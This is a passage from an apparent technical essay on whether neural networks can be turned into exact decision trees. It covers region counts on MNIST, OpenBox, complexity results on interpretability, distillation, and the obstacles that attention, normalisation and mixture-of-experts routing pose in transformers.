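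Some trees, such as the ones RENTT builds, contain only the branches seen in the data. If almost every MNIST image has a region to itself, such a tree built from the 60,000 training images would probably have no path for almost any new image. The problem may be milder for networks with fewer inputs. Monke and colleagues' forest network has 54 input features, and its pruned tree has 7.6 million nodes. If each path has one node per neuron and one for the leaf, the tree must have at least about 79,000 leaves for its 581,012 examples, so an average leaf contains only between one and seven examples.

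A leaf with only one image in it doesn't have to be useless for others, because its linear rule may be close to the rules of many other leaves. Sattelberg and colleagues tested this on four MNIST networks. For each of the ten digits, they collected the linear rules that give the digit's score for all training images and sorted them into groups of similar ones. For each test image, they then replaced the network's exact rule with the average rule of the nearest group. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly:

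| Rules per digit | One hidden layer, 128 neurons | Small convolutional network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 97.0 | 89.8 |
| Original network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |

Inception-v3 is still 96.6% accurate with ten rules per digit. Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that the number of regions is not necessarily a good measure of a network's complexity. Many of the regions seem to be small variations on one another.

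But these figures don't show that a small tree could replace the network. To find the nearest group for a test image, Sattelberg and colleagues first had to run the original network and compute its exact rule. Choosing the group may already determine much of the answer. Inception-v3 performs at chance level with one rule per digit and almost normally with ten, which could happen if the groups largely correspond to the ten digits. A tree would need its own tests to choose the group, and Sattelberg and colleagues didn't look for any. They also acknowledge that MNIST is an easy data set on which a purely linear classifier does fairly well.

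In a network with hundreds of inputs, a leaf usually gives an exact description of only one known example and the inputs very close to it. It is informative about other examples only if their rules are similar, and applying it to them loses the exactness that distinguishes a converted tree from a distilled one.

Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 are the only networks of realistic size in these measurements. Sattelberg and colleagues could include them because they could find the rule for one image by computing a gradient, without listing the regions. The exact counts come from small fully connected networks, and either the network has only a handful of inputs or the count covers only the regions along lines and planes in the input space. None of this work counts all the regions of a trained image classifier of realistic size. For language models, Fahradyan and colleagues' counts indicate how close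 the boundaries are, but not how many regions there are or how often two texts share one.

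## Whether anyone can read the resulting tree

A leaf that only one image reaches could still be worth reading if the path to it explained the network's decision about that image. Decision trees are known for being easy to interpret, and the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, quote this line and attribute the reputation to short paths, which often test far fewer features than the data contain. They argue that the grade is too generous even for ordinary trees. Converted trees are harder to interpret than ordinary ones.

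### What is left of the readable tree

The rent tree is easy to read because each test concerns one quantity with a name and a unit. The paths are short, each leaf holds a single number, and the whole tree fits on a page. In a tree converted from a neural network, an input still follows one path to one leaf, and a program can still run the tests one by one. But the path has a test for every hidden neuron, each test can involve every input variable, and the leaf holds a linear rule. Monke and colleagues, who built such trees with RENTT, found them too complex to understand in that form.

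A doctor reading a medical tree can check the test "age above 40" against the patient's file, ask why the threshold is 40 and not 45, and object if the test makes no medical sense. In a tree converted from a classifier of handwritten digits, a test multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight and compares the sum with a threshold. A single pixel rarely decides the result, since a bright pixel in one place can make up for a dark one elsewhere, and two images with nothing visibly in common can both pass. We can draw the weights as a picture, with one shade per pixel, and sometimes a recognisable shape appears. But for a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, a full path has 128 such pictures with 100,352 weights in total, and the 64 pictures for the second layer differ from branch to branch.

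A test that combines two features can be easy to read, though one that combines 784 is not. "Floor area minus 8 times the distance is above 20" describes a trade-off that a tenant would recognise, since a flat one kilometre further out needs 8 more square metres to pass. Carbonnel and colleagues give an example from a standard data set about whether to buy a car. Their best single-feature tree of depth 3 has five tests. A tree with two tests, each of which may combine two conditions, does about one percentage point better on average. Its first test rejects any car that seats fewer than three people or has low safety. They consider this tree arguably easier to interpret, and it does show at a glance which features matter most.

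Could we replace the weighted sums with single-feature tests? Each test would become readable, but the tree might become enormous. Take 20 yes/no inputs, written as 1 and 0, and a network that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and returns 0 otherwise. If s is the sum of the inputs, the network can compute

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − … − 2 ReLU(s − 19),

which takes 20 neurons. All their tests compare s with a threshold, so the converted tree needs only 21 leaves. A single-feature tree has to test all 20 inputs on every path, because changing any one of them changes the answer. It therefore has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves. Carbonnel and colleagues use the same function, called parity, to show that an ordinary tree can be exponentially larger than a multivariate one.

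### Reading one region at a time

We don't need the tree to understand a single prediction. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) presents OpenBox, which finds the linear rule and the region for one input directly. It runs the network on the input, records the state of every neuron and computes the effective matrix for that activation pattern. The recorded states also give the inequalities that define the region, and OpenBox removes those that follow from the others.

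For the network with neurons A, B and C and the input x = 2, y = 1, all three neurons are on. The rule is 3x − y − 3, and the region contains all points where x + y > 0, x − y > 0 and 3x − y > 3. None of these conditions follows from the other two, so OpenBox would keep all three.

The method takes little computation. For an image with 784 pixels and a network with hidden layers of 8 and 2 neurons, Chu and colleagues' formulas give about 22,000 multiplications, before the removal of unnecessary inequalities. To describe more of the network, OpenBox repeats the procedure for all training examples and lists the distinct regions with their rules. RENTT later does something similar, but OpenBox's list has no root or order of tests. When an input comes from a region that isn't on the list, OpenBox adds that region.

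Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on two tasks using small pictures of clothing: telling ankle boots from bags, and telling coats from pullovers. Each task had 8,000 training images. For each task, they trained an ordinary network and one with weights constrained to be non-negative and mostly zero. For comparison, they also trained logistic regression, which uses one linear rule for all images. Each network had ten hidden neurons, and therefore 1,024 possible activation patterns.

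| | Boots or bags | Coats or pullovers |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in use, ordinary network | 78 | 23 |
| Regions in use, constrained network | 3 | 18 |
| Test accuracy, ordinary network | 99.9% | 86.8% |
| Test accuracy, constrained network | 99.9% | 86.7% |
| Test accuracy, logistic regression | 99.7% | 83.9% |

Chu and colleagues then compared OpenBox with LIME on 600 test images per task. OpenBox's rules necessarily reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's approximations differed from them, especially for coats and pullovers, and some of its predicted probabilities fell outside 0 to 1. To measure consistency, they paired each image with its nearest neighbour and calculated the cosine similarity between the coefficients that each method gave for the two images. This similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. For OpenBox it was 1 on about half of the images, because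 an image and its neighbour often lay in the same region. LIME's similarities were clearly lower.

This consistency depends on the networks being tiny. With only 23 or 78 regions for thousands of images, neighbouring images often share a region. Images hardly ever share a region in the MNIST networks that Sattelberg and colleagues examined. OpenBox would almost never give two images the same rule there, so its consistency would depend on how similar the rules of nearby regions are.

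The coefficients were not always easy to understand either. For boots and bags, a picture of the coefficients highlighted sensible parts, such as the ankle and heel of the boot. For coats and pullovers, Chu and colleagues describe the ordinary network's coefficients as "cluttered". The constrained network was almost as accurate, and its pictures were much clearer, emphasising the collar and front of coats and the shoulders of pullovers. OpenBox is equally exact for both networks, so the improvement came from training a different network.

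The constrained network was also unusually simple. A single region contained 7,874 (98%) of its 8,000 training images of coats and pullovers, so anyone who understood that region's rule would understand nearly everything the network did with its training data. This is encouraging for people who can choose how to train a network, but it isn't evidence that OpenBox makes an arbitrary network readable.

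OpenBox can still help explain particular mistakes. The network classified one pullover as a coat because its white collar and front matched the coefficients for coats, while its dark shoulders didn't match those for pullovers. But the rule doesn't show how the network would treat a similar pullover just across the region's boundary. For that, a reader needs the neighbouring rules and the boundaries, each of which has up to 784 coefficients. Chu and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and didn't test whether other people could use them to predict the network's behaviour.

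### Structures for comparing networks

Other researchers keep the tests in sequence but make the tree smaller by letting several branches lead to the same node. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations*, call the result a typed affine decision structure. Its nodes hold tests on weighted sums and its leaves hold linear rules, as in a converted tree. A program builds the structure by running the network on symbols instead of numbers and branching at every ReLU. It can then merge parts that compute the same function and skip tests whose answers follow from earlier ones.

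The full tree for neurons A, B and C has seven tests and eight leaves. We can skip the test for C that no input passes, and all the paths where C is off can share one leaf, because they all return 0. The resulting structure has six tests and four leaves and gives the same output as the network for every input.

Schlüter and colleagues call these structures "as accessible to human understanding as decision trees". Their running example, a version of XOR with two inputs, supports this, but it is about as small as a useful example can be. They acknowledge that recognising digits requires special measures to keep the structures manageable.

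Comparing two networks is the more convincing use of the tree. One can place a copy of the second network's tree under every leaf of the first's and subtract the linear rules. If the difference is 0 on every path that an input can take, the two networks compute the same function. Otherwise, the combined tree shows exactly where they differ and by how much.

Suppose someone changes the two-neuron network from ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) to ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1.1). Each network's tree has three leaves, so subtracting one from the other gives nine paths, of which only four are possible. The difference is 0 for x up to 1, grows as x − 1 between 1 and 1.1, and stays at 0.1 after that. This proves that the outputs never differ by more than 0.1, which no number of test examples could prove. A program can check the leaves, so nobody has to read the tree to benefit from the proof.

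The computation these operations require grows exponentially with the size of the networks in the worst case. Equal functions can also have different-looking structures, so a program has to do the subtraction and can't just check whether two diagrams match. The comparison is much easier for ordinary single-feature trees. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two trees always agree, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the trees' size.

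### Questions that are easy for a tree

If computers do the reading, we can ask which questions they can answer quickly about each kind of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines one kind of model as more interpretable than another, with respect to a question, if answering that question about it falls in an easier complexity class. The paper compares single-feature trees (and a slightly more general kind of diagram) with ReLU networks and with perceptrons, using only models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. A perceptron has no hidden layer, so it is a single test on a weighted sum.

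| Question about an input and the model's answer | Single-feature tree | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these feature values guarantee the answer? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Can some k of the feature values guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
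| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. #P-complete problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete problems.

Trees do well because we can find the smallest change that alters an answer, and count the inputs that get a yes, by visiting each leaf once. To find the smallest change, we look at each leaf with the opposite answer and count the tests on its path that the input would fail. The lowest count is the result. To count the inputs that get a yes, we add up the inputs covered by each yes leaf. With ten yes-or-no features, a leaf after three tests covers 2⁷ = 128 inputs.

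ReLU networks do badly because they can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) is "not x", and ReLU(x + y − 1) is "x and y". Any formula can be built from these two operations, using about as many neurons as the formula has parts. Finding out whether any input makes the network output yes is then as hard as checking whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

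*Even-if Explanations* (2024) reports the same pattern for another question, how many features we could change without altering the answer. This number can be computed in polynomial time for trees and perceptrons but, under the usual assumptions, not for networks with hidden layers.

Converting a network into a tree doesn't necessarily make the questions quick to answer, because "polynomial" refers to the size of the tree, which can be far larger than the network. The single-feature tree for parity with 20 inputs has over a million leaves, though the network has only 20 neurons. Each further input doubles the number of leaves, and so doubles the work for an algorithm that visits every leaf once. A quick way to turn every network into a single-feature tree of moderate size would give a quick solution to NP-complete problems.

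Aytekin's exact conversion also doesn't produce single-feature trees. A perceptron is equivalent to a tree with one weighted-sum test and two constant leaves, and as the perceptron column shows, counting the inputs it answers yes to is already #P-complete. So even a converted tree with two leaves can lack one of the properties for which Barceló and colleagues rank trees above networks. Good approximate counts are still possible for a perceptron but, under the usual assumptions, not for ReLU networks in general.

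Some questions remain manageable once we have the converted tree. To find out whether certain feature values guarantee an answer, we can fix those values and check, for each leaf with a different answer, whether any input could still reach it. Each check involves solving a system of linear inequalities, which Carbonnel and colleagues point out can be done in polynomial time by linear programming if all the features are real numbers. They stress that the result depends on this assumption, and for multivariate tests in general the problem is NP-hard. Even with real-valued features, we need one check per leaf, and the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

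These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be much easier, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that their definition of interpretability isn't definitive, because most definitions refer to human readers. The results do show that changing the representation doesn't make a hard question easy if the new representation is exponentially larger.

### Tests that the explanation doesn't need

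Barceló and colleagues' table lists one problem as hard even for single-feature trees: finding the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the answer. This matters because readers usually take the path as the explanation. A path guarantees its answer but can contain tests that contribute nothing to it.

Izza and colleagues show how many unnecessary tests a path can contain, using a function that returns yes if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or x₃ and x₄ are both 1, and so on through the pairs. With four features, a standard program grows a tree that starts with x₁. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) passes through tests on all four features, although x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough for a yes. With 100 features, some paths have 100 tests when two would be enough. Every node of the four-feature tree is still necessary, because the tests on x₁ and x₂ are needed to classify other inputs. A tree has to test some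 feature first, so an input that qualifies through the last pair goes through all the earlier pairs before reaching it.

They looked for such redundant paths in trees that two programs grew from 80 public data sets. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with one program, which they had limited to a depth of 6, and 46.9% with the other, which grew deeper trees. On a data set of census records, the deeper tree had 255 paths. 75% of these were redundant, and the redundant paths covered 91% of all possible inputs. On average, 22% of the conditions in these redundant paths were unnecessary, so removing them would make most of the paths only somewhat shorter.

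For ordinary trees, unnecessary features are easy to remove. A program drops one feature from the path and checks whether any path with a different answer now fits the remaining conditions. If none does, the feature is unnecessary and stays out. Repeating this for every feature leaves a set from which no more can be removed, which took less than a second on average for the trees in the experiments. The result isn't always the smallest possible explanation. In one of Izza and colleagues' examples, the same answer has two sets that can't be reduced further, one with two features and one with three. Finding the smallest set is the NP-complete problem.

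Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, conclude from such findings that decision trees themselves must be explained. Converted trees need explaining even more, because their paths include every neuron whether or not it affects the answer. In Chu and colleagues' constrained network for boots and bags, two of the ten conditions were enough to define the region that held all but 12 of the 8,000 training images. But removing unnecessary conditions helps less in a converted tree than in an ordinary one, where removing a single-feature test also removes its feature. The conditions left in a converted path test weighted sums, which may still involve every pixel.

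### Small trees that only approximate

Distillation avoids the problem of size by training a smaller tree to approximate the network. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used trees whose tests give probabilities. Each node computes a weighted sum of the pixels and applies the sigmoid function to get the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed probability for each of the ten digits, and the tree uses the leaf that the input is most likely to reach for its prediction. Because the probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train all the tests together.

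Their network classified 99.21% of the MNIST test images correctly. A soft tree with eight levels of tests reached at most 94.45% when trained on the correct labels, and 96.76% when trained on the network's output probabilities. The output probabilities were more useful because they also show which wrong digits an image resembles.

This tree has 255 tests and 256 leaves, few enough for a person to look at them all. Each path contains 8 tests with 784 weights each, or 6,272 weights in total, compared with 100,352 for a full exact path through 128 neurons. But each test is still a weighted sum of pixels, which a reader has to interpret as a picture. A tree that tests one feature at a time would have simpler tests but might need many more of them, as in Nguyen and colleagues' sheepdog problem.

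Chu and colleagues object that there is always a gap between a network and a model that imitates it. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the soft tree made 324 errors and the network made 79, so on at least 245 images the tree was wrong and the network was right. The path through the tree can't explain the network's decision on those images, because it leads to a different one.

Even where a small tree agrees with the network, its path may give the wrong reasons, as with any model that matches only the outputs. But it can be good enough for a rough overview of which images the network treats alike. An exact tree is better suited to having a program prove that an output stays within a limit. It is harder to judge from this work how much either kind of tree helps people, because Izza and colleagues count features, Barceló and colleagues classify computing time, and neither measure involves a human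 reader.

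## Whether the comparison holds for transformers

Attention and layer normalisation, like smooth activation functions such as GELU, are obstacles to expressing current language models as exact trees with linear leaves.

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward block, a small ordinary network, works on each position separately. Each block takes a normalised copy of the current numbers as input and adds its output to the unnormalised numbers. Researchers call these running totals the residual stream. The additions are skip connections, which the tree construction can handle.

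### Smooth and gated activations

One yes/no test per neuron is enough for ReLU because it has only two multipliers, 1 and 0. Many language models use a smooth function instead, such as

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z),

where sigmoid(z) rises gradually from 0 to 1. Swish multiplies a sum of 1 by 0.73 and a sum of 2 by 0.88, and no two sums have the same multiplier.

Aytekin extends his claim to smooth functions by treating them as piecewise linear with infinitely many pieces. The tree then has infinitely many branches after a single neuron, which he concedes "might not be a useful result". Inputs share a branch only if they give the neuron exactly the same sum. If the first layer has at least as many neurons as the input has dimensions, its sums normally determine the input, so each leaf covers a single input and the tree is a table listing the output for every input.

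Aytekin suggests keeping the tree finite by replacing the smooth function with one made of a few straight pieces. The tree then matches the altered network exactly but only approximates the original. For example, replacing Swish with ReLU changes a neuron's output by up to 0.28, and later layers receive the changed output. Using more pieces reduces the error but makes the tree even larger.

Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a further complication. Its activation function, SwiGLU, computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them entry by entry:

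SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx.

Replacing Swish with ReLU would not make this layer piecewise linear. If both weighted sums equal x, for example, the output for positive x is their product, x². Villani and McBurney encountered the same problem with the LSTM.

### Attention

Aytekin claims his result for any neural network but doesn't discuss attention. An attention block multiplies each position's numbers by three weight matrices to get three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the block multiplies that position's query by the key of each position it is allowed to use, which gives each of those positions a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the block returns the weighted average of the values. Both these weights and the values depend on the input, so the block multiplies one input-dependent quantity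 by another.

Suppose a text has two positions, with the numbers 1 and 2, and each position's query, key and value all equal its number. For the second position, the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 2 = 4. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.12 and 0.88, so the output is 1.88. If we double both numbers, the scores become 8 and 16, nearly all the weight goes to the second position, and the output is almost 4 instead of 3.76, which is double the first output. The weights vary continuously with the numbers, so there is no region, however small, where one linear rule gives the output.

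Regions do appear in a limiting case, when the scores are divided by a number called the temperature before softmax and that number approaches zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores 2 and 4 already give the first position a weight of only about two billionths, and in the limit the block copies the value with the highest score. In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) prove that if the keys are fixed, the queries that select a given key then form a region with flat sides, much like a polytope of a ReLU network. For N tokens, L layers and H heads (attention units that work in parallel), the maximum number of regions grows like N^(H·L), as long as H is smaller than the number of dimensions. With 100 tokens, two heads and two layers, that is on the order of 100 million.

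The keys in a real model are not fixed, because the model computes them from the same text as the queries. Each score is then a product of quantities that both depend on the input, so the boundary where two scores are equal is generally curved in input space. Su and Liu also show that ordinary softmax gives the highest weight to the same token as the limiting case, and that the difference shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundaries. The regions therefore approximate attention well where one token gets nearly all of it, but poorly where several tokens share it.

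### Layer normalisation

Aytekin writes that "popular normalization layers are linear" and that we can merge them into a neighbouring layer after training. This is true of batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers. After training, it subtracts the same stored mean and divides by the same stored standard deviation for every input.

Transformers use layer normalisation (LayerNorm) or a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divide by a number computed from the input. RMSNorm divides a list of numbers by its root mean square. For the list (1, 7), the mean of the squares is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and returns (0.2, 1.4). It returns the same result for (2, 14), whereas a linear function would double the result. We can't merge this step into a matrix of fixed weights because the divisor changes with the input.

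Normalisation is also a problem for people who accept the regions but reject the tree. Neel Nanda raised it in response to Black and colleagues' proposal to use polytopes as units of meaning. Normalising the residual stream rescales it, which leaves a feature's direction unchanged but may move it into a different polytope, a problem if its meaning depends on the polytope. The scaling factor also depends on all the features present, so it would be hard for the model to control. Nanda suggested that training should therefore strongly favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

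Suppose the first of two numbers measures how strongly a text is about ducks, and the normalisation scales the pair to length 1. The pair (3, 0) becomes (1, 0), and (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). A neuron that switches on when the first scaled number is above 0.8 switches on for the first pair but not the second, even though the original measure of ducks was 3 in both.

Black and colleagues replied that this seemed reasonable and that they hadn't thought much about LayerNorm. They said a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If all the boundaries pass through the origin, every polytope extends outwards without limit, and rescaling can't move a point out of it. They added that each layer is still nonlinear, so an explanation has to account for the nonlinearities somewhere. Nanda answered that the case for directions doesn't depend on the network being linear. Nonlinear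 steps turn meaningful directions into new meaningful directions, and researchers have to explain how. He also noted that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so the existence of polytopes can't show that they are useful for understanding a trained network.

The condition in the reply is less unusual than it sounds. A neuron without a bias switches on when w · x > 0, so multiplying x by a positive number never changes whether it switches on. Many openly available language models have no biases in these layers. If such a model used ReLU, the regions for the normalised input of a single feed-forward block would be sets of directions, and the two views would largely agree there. Nanda's objection is stronger for models with biases, although he mentioned a possible way around it: some GPT-2 models seem to have one direction in the residual stream with a very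 large value. If one number is always around 100 and the others are small, LayerNorm divides by nearly the same amount for every input, and information about the size of the other numbers is kept. Neither side tested how strongly LayerNorm favours directions.

### A linear map for a single prompt

Part of the piecewise-linear picture carries over to transformers. For a given input, a model's output can still be written exactly as a linear map applied to that input. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, observes that each of the operations that aren't piecewise linear has the form A(x) · x, where A(x) is a multiplier that depends on the input x. The multiplier is sigmoid(z) for Swish, 1 divided by the size of the list for normalisation, and the softmax weights for attention, which multiply the values.

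Golden runs the model on a prompt and then treats all these multipliers as constants. Only multiplications by fixed numbers and additions remain, as in a ReLU network with a known activation pattern. The result is one matrix per token,

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + J_k x_k,

where x₀ to x_k are the embeddings of the tokens and y is the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. Golden calls this set of matrices the detached Jacobian, because it comes from the software's usual procedure for computing derivatives (the Jacobian) with the multipliers detached from the calculation. The method requires layers without biases but no change to the model's weights and no extra training.

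He tested it on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters. With double-precision arithmetic, the matrices reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, close to rounding error. The ordinary Jacobian's error was much larger. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covered models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision. Computing the matrices for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters. Each embedding in that model has 3,072 numbers, so the eight matrices contain about 75 million entries in total.

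The matrices have a simple structure, which makes so large a map easier to read. A singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into patterns, each with one input direction and one output direction, and ranks them by strength. In most of the matrices, a few patterns dominated. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the 3-billion-parameter Llama predicts "most". The strongest patterns had input directions close to the embeddings of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and output directions that correspond to "most" and "first". Some of the other words Golden decoded had no clear connection to the prompt, and those from early layers were unintelligible.

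Even an exact reconstruction of the output for a single prompt doesn't show that a matrix describes how the model works, because infinitely many matrices can turn any given non-zero input into any given output. Golden's matrices describe the model better than an arbitrary choice would because they contain the multipliers the model used, but they leave out how the model arrived at those multipliers. For example, they include the model's choice of which earlier words to attend to only as a set of constants.

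### Why the map is not a leaf

In a ReLU network, the linear rule also holds for every other input in the region, and its coefficients give the output's response to small changes. Golden's map has neither property, as a single Swish neuron shows. At z = 2 the multiplier is 0.88, so the map is 0.88z and correctly gives 1.76. At z = 3 the same map gives 2.64, while Swish gives 2.86. If z rises from 2 to 2.1, the true output rises by 0.109 but the map's output rises by only 0.088, because the map holds the multiplier constant while the true multiplier grows with z. The derivative at 2 is 1.09, which gives the correct small change, but multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76. For ReLU, the multiplier and the derivative are the same number, so one rule gives both the output and its response to small changes.

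Golden acknowledges this limit. He calls the model "pointwise" linear instead of piecewise linear and says the matrices will be extremely different a short distance away. He also argues that this matters less for language models, because the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points and there may be little reason to explore the space between them.

That is fair, but it makes the map less like a decision tree. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible prompts of eight tokens. We could build a finite tree that tests each token in turn and has Golden's matrices in its leaves, but it would have one leaf per prompt, and no leaf would guarantee anything about another prompt. The exact tree for an image classifier is not much better in practice, since hardly any two MNIST images share a leaf. Still, each image's leaf covers a small neighbourhood around it, and a program can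 check the boundaries of that neighbourhood.

In one experiment, Golden took the matrices from a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of other phrases, and mixed the result with the model's normal activations. Qwen 3 then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". The matrices evidently contain information about the bridge, which the exact reconstruction alone could not show. But applying them adds the old prompt's content to the new one, whereas a leaf's rule would give the correct output for any input that reaches that leaf. Golden describes these trials, one for each of three models, as pilot results.

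He hopes that computing the maps for many prompts will reveal common patterns. This could work if related prompts have similar maps, just as Sattelberg and colleagues found that a few average rules could represent many regions. Any such pattern would be a statistical finding about the model, not an exact equivalence.

### Experts as branches

Many current language models contain real branches. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward block with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top models with disclosed designs on the website Artificial Analysis were all mixture-of-experts models.

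A small component called the router chooses the experts. As *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) sets out, the router computes a weighted sum of the token's current numbers for every expert, keeps the K experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs with weights that come from a softmax of those scores. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) describes this top-K choice as the de facto standard. If h is the list of current numbers and w₁ and w₂ are the router's weights for two experts, the first expert beats the second when

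(w₁ − w₂) · h > 0.

This is an oblique split. The model runs only the selected experts, whereas a ReLU network computes every neuron's sum whichever region the input is in. An expert layer's output can also jump, like a decision tree's but unlike a ReLU network's. When two experts tie for the last selected place, a tiny change in h can replace one with the other, and their outputs may be quite different.

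The resemblance to a tree is still limited. The test is linear in h but not in the embeddings, because earlier attention blocks, normalisations and experts compute h nonlinearly from the text. Each expert contains a smooth gated activation, so a path does not end in a linear rule. When K is above 1, a token also follows several branches at once.

The branches also merge again after each expert layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) points out that the weighted sum of the experts enters the residual stream exactly as the output of an ordinary feed-forward block does. Every token can then reach the same experts in the next layer, whatever route it took before. We could still draw the network as a tree by copying the later layers under every branch, as in the conversion of a ReLU network. Within a layer, however, the separation between experts limits how we can compare two inputs.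 The same paper splits the difference between a model's responses to two inputs into a part from the gate and a part from the value it multiplies. This is impossible in an expert layer, because the two inputs may go to different experts and have no gate in common.

With N experts in each of L layers, there are N^L possible paths, even if we follow only the highest-scoring expert in each layer. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of these paths. Single choices of expert are hard to interpret. *RouterInterp* (2026) reports that no single concept captures when the router picks an expert, and instead explains each expert by a combination of several features. Ye and colleagues argue that a sequence of choices is more meaningful than any one choice. They traced 500 colons through a Qwen model with 48 expert layers and found visibly different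 paths for colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something, and colons in clock times.

They also grouped about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text by their path through nine middle layers of the model GPT-OSS-20B. Tokens with the same path often had related meanings in different languages. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word "grasa" (fat), and another contained brand names.

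To find out what determines the router's choices, Ye and colleagues used its weights to split h into a part that can affect the choice in that layer and a part that, by simple algebra, can't. When they clustered tokens by the first part across the nine layers, ten tokens sampled from a cluster included 4.3 different ones on average, compared with 1.1 for the second part. Clusters based on the first part therefore depend less on repeats of the same word. An automated check rated at least 95% of the clusters as interpretable in both cases, so the first part isn't easier to interpret.

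They also claim that the readable part carries almost no information about which experts the next layer will use. But a simple predictor trained on it picked the next layer's top expert correctly about 35% of the time, which seems too high to fit that claim when each layer has between 32 and 128 experts. Their paths also follow only the highest-scoring expert, so they leave out much of the computation when a layer uses several.

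Even when a token's path through the experts is meaningful, a reader learns less from it than from a path in a decision tree, where the leaf fixes the rule for the output. Two tokens can take the same path through the experts and still lead to different predictions, because attention and the smooth computations inside the experts depend on the rest of the text.

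## Why one branch can rarely be changed alone

In an ordinary decision tree, the leaf alone determines the output, so a wrong answer is easy to correct by changing the leaf that the input reaches. In a tree converted from a ReLU network, each leaf has a linear rule. For nearly all leaves, changing only that leaf's rule produces a tree that no ReLU network of any size can compute.

### Editing a tree

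Suppose the letting agent finds that 900 euros is too low for large flats more than 5 kilometres from the centre. The agent can change the number to 950, and the estimates for all other flats stay the same, because no other leaf uses that number. If only the flats beside a lake are more expensive, the agent can replace the leaf with a new test and two new leaves without changing the other branches. Wang and Ročková point out that a tree's regions and the values in them are independent parameters. In a ReLU network, both depend on the same weights.

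Some changes to a tree are harder. For example, new data may show that the best first question is whether the flat has a lift. The agent can add this test under each of the three existing leaves, but a tree grown from scratch might put it at the root and need fewer leaves. Utgoff's programs from the late 1980s, which update a tree as data arrive, record in each node how well the alternative tests would have done. When another test overtakes the current one, the program moves it up and rearranges the branches below. Hoeffding trees, which Domingos and Hulten introduced in 2000 for endless streams of data, delay each split until it is almost certain which test is best. If test scores lie between 0 and 1 and we accept a one-in-ten-million chance of error, confirming a lead of 0.09 over the second-best test takes about 1,000 examples, and confirming a lead of 0.01 takes about 81,000. Correcting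 a leaf always takes little work, but changing the top of a tree can require many examples or a lot of rearranging.

### One weight in several rules

The two-neuron network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) outputs 0 when x is below 0, x between 0 and 1, and 2x − 1 above 1. Suppose we want to change the middle rule to 2x. We can do this by doubling the output weight of neuron A, which computes ReLU(x). But neuron A is also on above 1, so its weight appears in that rule too. The rule above 1 becomes 3x − 1, and the output for x = 3 rises from 5 to 8.

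A second change can't undo the damage, because the output would have to be 2x up to x = 1 and 2x − 1 after that. At x = 1 the first rule gives 2 and the second gives 1, so the output would need to jump, which a ReLU network can't do.

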